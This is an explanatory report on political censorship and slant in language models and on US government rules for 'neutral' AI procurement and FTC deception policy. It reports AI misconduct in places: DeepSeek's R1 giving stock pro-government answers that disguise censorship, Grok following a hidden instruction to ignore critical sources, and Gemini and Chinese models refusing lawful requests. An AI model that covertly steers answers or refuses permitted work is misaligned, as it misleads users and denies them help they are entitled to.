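Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked newer models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the setting, using, for example, Beijing and Shanghai in one version, Washington and Atlanta in another, and two invented towns in a third. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, and treated the foreign and invented places alike. They also refused to help organise people more often than they refused to help express an opinion,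 even when the people were gathering peacefully to support the government.

This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors removed calls for collective action more consistently than criticism of the government. But the Western models in the Oversight Board's test also refused to write flyers more often than limericks, so reluctance to help people mobilise isn't unique to Chinese models. The effect of naming China is more distinctive of them. For 29 of 32 matched questions in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, at least one Chinese model censored the version about China but not the Western one.

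It is less certain that Chinese models refuse more political requests in general. Liu and colleagues compared four Chinese and four US models on harmful requests, and found that the gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for non-political ones. That difference could be due to chance, since 17 of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four would produce one at least as large. It also disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded.

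Some test questions also make censorship look more common than it is, because any cautious model would refuse them. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting.

### Training text, post-training or a filter in the app

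Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1 and run it without the company's servers. In the official app, filters interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as Tiananmen, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). If these filters were the only restriction, a downloaded copy would answer freely.

Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored, after removing any that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China for 97.3% of these prompts and refused outright for only 2.7%. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. A study that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship. R1 also skipped its usual reasoning in these answers, so comparing the reasoning with the answer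 would not have revealed what was left out.

Training text explains part of the favourable tone. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found wording from Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of training text. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained a Llama 2 model on 6,400 government-scripted articles, and its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Commercial models from US companies also described China's institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. A government that fills the web with its own text can therefore influence models from companies it doesn't regulate.

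Training text is a weaker explanation for refusals. If refusals came mainly from gaps in censored Chinese writing, the same models should refuse far less in English. Pan and Xu found that refusals differed much less between the two languages than between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Other measures vary more by language. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Either the training text or post-training done mostly in Chinese could cause that difference.

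*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives more direct evidence about post-training. The study adjusted a Qwen base model until the model's internal activity matched that of the finished chatbot on harmless prompts. The two still differed sharply on prompts about topics sensitive in China, while a pair of Llama models treated the same way did not. This suggests that Qwen's sensitivity to these topics arose in post-training, though the comparison can't show whether anyone intended it. Post-training is also the most likely source of R1's stock answers, and the app's filters add a further layer.

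These habits affect people outside China if they survive when other companies build on Chinese models. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that the US company CTGT trained a model on a DeepSeek model's answers, and that the new model did not inherit the censorship. But MPF's *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the government's influence. Both can be right, because a developer who trains a new model on selected answers can leave out the political ones, while a developer who adapts the Chinese model itself starts with everything that model has learned. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells customised models.

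### Models as moderators of other people's posts

Companies also use language models to decide whether posts break the rules of their platforms. If the model is wrong, the company may remove a post by someone who has never used a chatbot.

Models sometimes differ in what they classify as hate speech. In 2025, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania tested seven moderation systems on the same invented sentences and found that the systems differed widely in how severely they rated them, depending on the group under attack. A post could therefore stay up on one platform and be removed from another, even if both had the same written rule.

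*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports even larger gaps among four small models. On one collection of posts, Ministral 8B's rate of disagreement with human labels was often 70% or higher, while another model's was usually between 30% and 50%. If the labels are yes or no, tossing a coin would give a rate of about 50%, so Ministral's result suggests a misunderstanding of the task more than a strict or lenient standard for hate speech.

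A detailed policy can make models label content more alike. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models that applied the rules of the social network Bluesky usually gave the same label. Their disagreements followed a pattern, with Gemma 4 often labeling posts rude that Qwen 3.5 labeled acceptable. The policy's wording can also affect accuracy. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), rewriting a policy in a style meant for human reviewers raised accuracy on hate speech by about five percentage points.

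A model that answers consistently can still be wrong. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines how language models judge posts containing slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Each model explained its verdicts in nearly the same words each time, and the wording was similar across models. If a model misreads such a post, trying again or asking a second model may produce the same mistake.

A model's politics could also affect what it identifies as hate speech. Debevc and colleagues, whose questionnaires placed most models on the libertarian left, told models to adopt political personas and then identify hate speech. The personas had modest effects compared with model size and the group a post attacked. This is reassuring about brief instructions to act as a conservative or a progressive, but it doesn't show that slant from training is harmless. When Feng, Park and colleagues retrained small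 models on partisan text in 2023, the left-leaning models became better at recognising hate speech against minorities, and the right-leaning ones at recognising it against groups such as white people and men.

### Three meanings of censorship

People who accuse a chatbot of censorship may mean that a company made an editorial choice they dislike, that officials pressured the company, or that the law forbade an answer. A user may see the same refusal in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Customers can leave a company over its editorial choices, and courts can examine official pressure, but a company bound by a censorship law may have no lawful way to answer.

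Google's image generator is an example of editorial choice. In February 2024, users found that Gemini drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943, and sometimes refused to draw white people. Within days, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, wrote publicly that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests that clearly should not show a range, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended. This account fits both the inaccurate pictures and the refusals, and describes no government involvement. Google began restoring the feature that August with a new image model.

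Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta for defamation in a Delaware court in April 2025, saying that from August 2024 its chatbot had wrongly linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta had tried to fix the problem by stopping the chatbot from discussing him, but he alleged that the false claims later returned in its voice feature. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised and admitted that the fix had not addressed the underlying problem. The two sides settled in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. Although the lawsuit was about defamation, blocking his name was an editorial choice by Meta, and such a crude filter could suppress accurate information about him along with the false claims.

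On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not Musk's xAI. He suspected that the Biden administration had pressed companies to restrict lawful speech in AI products, and he asked for their communications with it on the subject. The committee did not publish the companies' replies when the deadline for documents passed two weeks later. The administration had openly urged AI companies to reduce bias and discrimination, and several had made voluntary commitments to it in 2023. Neither that public encouragement nor Jordan's letters prove coercion, which would require evidence such as a threat or a demand to suppress particular views.

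In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had been asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey said that three of six chatbots had put Trump last and that one had refused to answer. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records. The chatbot that refused was reportedly Microsoft's Copilot, so Microsoft received a letter even though its product had not ranked Trump. The companies did not publish their replies, and Bailey left for a post at the FBI that September without announcing a lawsuit over the rankings.

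Ranking presidents on antisemitism involves both facts and judgement, and the chatbots may well have judged Trump unfairly. But a company that faces a demand for its internal records over one unflattering answer has a reason to change that answer even if it was fair. Courts have not settled how far the US Constitution limits such demands.

China's rules are the clearest case of state-mandated refusals, because they prohibit whole categories of political content and the government can penalise companies that don't comply. But the law may not explain every refusal. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. No rule bans tourism, so the refusal more likely came from an over-broad restriction by the company than from the law.

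The refusals the Oversight Board found in Western models are harder to classify, because the board could not tell whether they came from training text, a company's caution or a government's request. It wants companies to publish the government requests they receive, and to tell users when a law, an official request or a company policy has affected an answer.

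## Government rules on neutral AI

Officials in Congress and the states have mostly pressed AI companies through letters and demands for records. Since July 2025, the Trump administration has also been writing rules based on two existing federal powers. The government can refuse to buy a model it considers partisan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that mislead the public about their products.

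### The two principles in the executive order

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", he said that day, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The text of the order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is drier. Federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles:

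- **Truth-seeking.** The model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Its developers do not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in its output, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find them.

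The order names only one dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and all three of its cautionary examples concern progressive views. One is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Later documents are more even-handed. The budget office's guidance repeats the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI, and another agency named DEI in a draft contract clause in March 2026 but removed it in June. If applied fairly, the later wording would also exclude a model with a hidden conservative agenda. Gab's Arya might still qualify, because Gab advertises its conservative principles.

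### What vendors have to hand over

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, worked out the details in a memorandum known as M-26-04. In it, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things whenever they buy a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, the known risks and the results of evaluations
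- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

Large developers already publish most of this. The developer chooses which evaluations go on the card, so none of the four has to include a test for political slant, and a vendor could meet the minimum without ever running one.

An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the chatbot, can also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. The memorandum gives paired prompts as an example of such a test. The agency can also ask about training done abroad and about any changes made to comply with the rules of governments other than the US federal government, including China, the European Union, and US states such as Colorado.

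The memorandum tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which gives an agency grounds to end a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix the problem and pays the cost of removing the model if it does not. The rules exempt national security systems, though the memorandum encourages agencies to apply them to those systems where practicable. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

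### How the Energy Department applies the rules

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a clause for them to insert in contracts. The clause is considerably stricter than the minimum in M-26-04. Contractors must test for ideological bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. They must also give notice before changing a model in ways that could affect its neutrality, and apply the same terms to their subcontractors.

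Suppose the department buys a chatbot for its website, and tests show that it regularly gives fuller answers to people who want to close coal plants than to people who want to keep them open. The department can send the contractor a notice of non-compliance. The contractor then has a set period to submit and carry out a correction plan at its own expense. If the contractor fails to do so, the department can withhold payment, switch off parts of the system, record the failure for future bids, or end the contract.

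The clause requires that a system "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This covers unintended bias, which the executive order arguably does not. But "viewpoint" is very broad. A chatbot that correctly states that Joe Biden won the 2020 election disfavours the view that he lost. The truth-seeking principle requires that answer, but the clause has no rule for conflicts between the two principles and no threshold for "systematic" bias. For now, the clause does not apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

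The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed its own clause in June 2026. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the government could run automated tests at any time without notice. It would reveal its questions and methods only if it cited the results against a contractor. Secret questions make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but they also prevent contractors from pointing out a badly designed test before it costs them money. The draft lists ways a developer might introduce dogma, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a model retrieves. The inclusion of retrieved documents matters because OpenAI left web search out of its own bias test.

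An earlier draft would have barred models from refusing government requests because of a company's discretionary policies. The agency removed that provision after contractors objected, but it made the neutrality duty stricter. The earlier draft required only commercial efforts to comply. Contractors would now have to "ensure" compliance, even if another company built the model.

### What a ban on intentional encoding leaves untouched

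Much of the evidence on political slant points to causes that nobody chose for political reasons. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the published training collections, raters may prefer answers that sound normal to them, and models seem to learn the reputations of news outlets from what other people wrote. If a chatbot stresses the case for abolishing the electoral college for these reasons, its developer has not intentionally encoded a judgement. The order's broader ban on manipulating answers might not apply either, since "manipulate" usually implies a purpose.

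Political bias from post-training can be hard to classify as intentional or unintentional. For example, a company might tell raters to mark down harmful answers, and the raters might then penalise conservative arguments about immigration more often than progressive ones. The company intended the rule but perhaps not its political effect. If the company measures the effect and releases the model anyway, the effect is harder to call unintentional, but the order does not address that case.

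Under the exception for visible judgements, a company could also give a model openly partisan instructions and still comply, provided that users can readily find them. The order allows vendors to be transparent by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, but it does not define "readily accessible", so a contracting officer may accept a document on a developer's website even if the people reading the model's answers never see it.

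### How the FTC turns slant into deception

The procurement rules apply only to companies that want federal business, while the FTC's proposal would apply to the whole consumer market. The proposal stems from another executive order, 14365, which Trump signed on the day M-26-04 came out. That order required the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to publish a draft for comment.

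Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and was material, meaning it could affect what the consumer does. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains how the agency would apply this test to AI. Under the proposal, companies have represented, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems faithfully pursue what users ask for, so users reasonably expect answers that aim at accuracy. A company misleads them if it secretly steers answers toward another goal. The FTC's example is a developer that covertly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

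The FTC would not treat ordinary mistakes as deception, such as when a model invents a court case because of the limits of the technology. A false claim about how rarely this happens could be deceptive, though. A company can also protect itself by disclosing its goals, but the disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service might not be enough, especially if the company still advertises the best possible answer.

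The theory fits one known case well. In February 2025, Grok had an undisclosed instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, which could change its answer to a largely factual question. The theory is a poor fit for a general lean that a model picks up from its training text, because nobody steered the model toward it.

Consumer expectations are the weakest part of the FTC's argument. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out in their joint comment that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data on what people expect. Many Americans already think chatbots lean left, so it is hard to argue that they believe chatbots are neutral. The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall gives the FTC better support for the claim that slant is material, because respondents were more willing to consider using a model when its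 answers seemed less slanted.

At the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. It is unclear whether the FTC has adopted a final version since. Even if adopted, the statement would not be binding law, and the FTC would still have to persuade a court that a particular company had broken Section 5.

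### Would the policy override Colorado's law?

The FTC's main example of a troublesome state law is Colorado's. The original 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act required measures against discrimination by algorithms. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that the act did not expressly require companies to "embed ideological bias", the charge made in the executive order. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, and the new version applies from January 2027.

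The new law covers systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers have to supply documentation, and businesses that use the systems have to notify the people affected. The law also determines how liability is divided between developers and their customers when someone sues for discrimination under existing law. It does not apply to a chatbot's answer about the electoral college. The FTC is concerned that a developer who fears liability will adjust a system's output to avoid unequal results without telling users.

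A federal law can override a conflicting state law even if it does not say so. Courts recognise a conflict when nobody can obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to the purpose of the federal one. The International Center for Law & Economics knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act as well. The FTC's approach to disclosure supports this, since a company could follow Colorado's law and tell its users that it has done so.

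The obstacle argument is more promising for the FTC. Arnold & Porter suggest that the agency might argue that state laws push developers into changes too complicated to disclose fully. But a law can make honesty harder without requiring deception, and the FTC would need evidence that disclosure fails in practice. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argues that obeying laws passed to protect consumers isn't deceptive.

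A policy statement also lacks the legal force to displace a state law. The joint comment cites a close precedent from the Federal Communications Commission, which adopted a policy statement on open access to the internet in 2005 and tried to enforce it against the cable company Comcast in 2008. A federal appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010 because policy statements do not give an agency new powers. The FTC can still argue in a particular case that Section 5 overrides a state duty, but the court would decide.

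### Free speech and the Supreme Court cases

The joint commenters mainly object that the First Amendment prevents the government from judging which political answers are accurate enough. They rely most on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social networks could moderate posts. The Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts for a feed, and that it is "no job for government" to correct the balance. The commenters argue that a company makes similar choices when it selects training data, guides raters and writes system prompts.

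They support this with older decisions:

| Case | What the Court decided | How the commenters use it |
|---|---|---|
| *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) | Florida could not make newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised | The state may not impose balance, even where a few owners dominate |
| *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) | Video games are protected speech | Content that responds to its user can still be speech |
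| *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) | Congress could not make it a crime simply to lie about military medals | The government has no general power to police truth |
| *Zauderer* (1985) and *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) | The state may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information, within limits | A company need not announce that it has put ideology above accuracy |

*Moody* did not settle the question for chatbots. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority opinion, wrote separately that a platform's free speech claim might be weaker if its owners left the decisions to an AI system. An editor chooses a newspaper's articles, but nobody at OpenAI reads most of ChatGPT's answers before users do. The commenters can reply that people chose the rules behind those answers.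 By that reasoning, a company's free speech claim is strongest when it deliberately shapes political answers, which is also when the FTC's theory applies most clearly.

The ACLU (2026) distinguishes uses of AI that involve protected speech or editorial activity from uses that do not. A chatbot explaining the case for the electoral college fits more naturally in the first group, and a program that rejects job applicants in the second. The FTC's draft applies the same idea of accuracy to both.

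Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, defends part of the plan on similar grounds, arguing that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues goals materially different from the ones they expect. The joint commenters accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company promises one thing and secretly builds another. But they object to treating a vague promise such as "accurate" as a promise of political neutrality, and then requiring the company to redesign its model or publish a disclaimer. The FTC would have a strong case against a company that advertised neutrality and hid a partisan instruction, but a much weaker one against a company that promised only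 to be helpful and accurate.

Government buying decisions raise fewer constitutional problems. The joint commenters concede that Executive Order 14319 may well be lawful for models the government buys, because the government can choose what speech it adopts. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government could not require health groups to adopt its opposition to prostitution in exchange for funding, because that condition reached beyond the programme being funded. A vendor might make a similar argument if an agency demanded changes to the model that everyone uses. Using a separate system prompt for the government's version would avoid the problem.

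### Who would decide what is accurate?

A rule requiring AI to be truthful gives power to whoever decides what is true. The joint commenters note that the Trump White House still maintains that the 2020 election was "rigged and stolen". They warn that a future administration could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines, and say they would object to that too. The law firm Spencer Fane also raises the possibility of such a reversal in *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*.

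They also predict that the FTC would enforce the policy unevenly. The agency took no action over the Grok episodes of 2025, while Trump has called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". The Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million soon after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but this is poor evidence of favouritism because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling that summer. The FTC's inaction on Grok is more relevant, although the agency had not yet published its theory. If it adopts the policy, its first few targets will be better evidence of whether enforcement is uneven.

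Free-market critics share some of the FTC's aims but object to its method. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) supports action against a patchwork of state rules, and counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related bills, most of them in the states. Companies can't build 50 versions of a model, so the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone. But R Street rejects "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC and wants Congress to write a national framework. That would address the complaint that the FTC lacks authority over state law, though the free-speech objection would remain if Congress wrote its own neutrality rule.

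### Do models start out neutral?

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with counterparts from 19 other states and the District of Columbia, disputes the premise that AI output is neutral until a developer interferes. The attorneys general argue that developers shape a model as soon as they select its training data, which has biases of its own, so correcting a bias can make a product more accurate. One of their examples is a hiring program that automatically rejected older applicants. Its owner paid $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit. The attorneys general add that most customers expect a product to comply with the law.

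Research on training text supports critics who say that models have no neutral starting point. OLMo 3 already leaned left as a base model. Telling a model to present both sides is also a form of steering, and without that instruction users would probably get more slanted answers. The FTC can reply that its theory doesn't require a neutral starting point, only a hidden goal that users would not expect. But words such as "distort" and "suppress" imply that there is an undistorted answer, and the FTC has not explained how to find one for political questions.

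The attorneys general go too far when they write that changes to comply with the law never reduce accuracy. Google tuned its image generator to show a range of people, which made some historical pictures inaccurate. No law required that tuning, but a developer worried about liability could make the same kind of mistake. Whether a correction improves a model depends on what it changes, so someone has to test the model before and after.

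### Could any published test prove a breach?

The executive order concerns a developer's intentions, the Energy Department's clause covers default behaviour, and the FTC looks at hidden steering. No published test measures all three.

| Test | What it could help to show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | One party's supporters regularly get worse help | Slant in answers to neutral questions; intent |
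| Ratings by readers from both parties | Default answers that strike both sides as slanted | Whether accurate facts caused the rating; omissions readers don't notice |
| The same model with and without its system prompt | The effect of instructions the company wrote | Steering through post-training |
| Identical articles under different outlets' names | A preference for some outlets because of who they are | Pages the search engine never returned; intent |

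Paired prompts are the method that both M-26-04 and the Energy Department mention, but the usual score doesn't show which side a model favours. If a model passes 99% of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, about 14 pairs fail. If the Republican request got the worse answer in all 14, that would be strong evidence of a systematic lean, because failures equally likely to hurt either party would all fall on the same side only about once in 8,000 tests. A split of 10 to 4 would be much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time. A model that passes only 95% of the pairs, with 34 failures against each party, is less consistent but favours neither. An agency should therefore ask how many pairs failed and which side got the worse answer in each.

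A lopsided result cannot prove that anyone intended it. To show intent, an agency would need documents such as the system prompt, the instructions to raters or internal messages. M-26-04 lets agencies request the system prompt but does not require them to, and it does not specifically mention rater instructions or internal messages. An agency that asks only for the minimum would have little basis for judging whether a developer had broken the order's ban on intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments.

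The joint commenters think a law requiring companies to publish system prompts might survive a constitutional challenge, because the text already exists and companies would not have to declare an ideology. They are more doubtful about compulsory benchmark scores, since reviews have found that many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to. A published prompt may still omit other instructions, such as those from old code that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

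### Other routes: China and the Netherlands

China regulates the content of answers directly by requiring companies to uphold "core socialist values". The government sets the approved position on subjects such as Taiwan, which makes compliance easier to judge than under the American rules. A chatbot can therefore break the rules by giving a fair account of a dispute.

The Dutch data protection authority instead warned voters, before the parliamentary election of October 2025, not to use chatbots for voting advice. It had tested four of them, and in more than half of the tests their first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, whatever views the user had described. They almost never recommended some smaller parties, even to users who held those parties' positions. Such a chatbot could have appeared balanced on a score that averaged left and right. American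 tests that compare only Democrats with Republicans would also have trouble detecting unfair treatment of independents and third parties.
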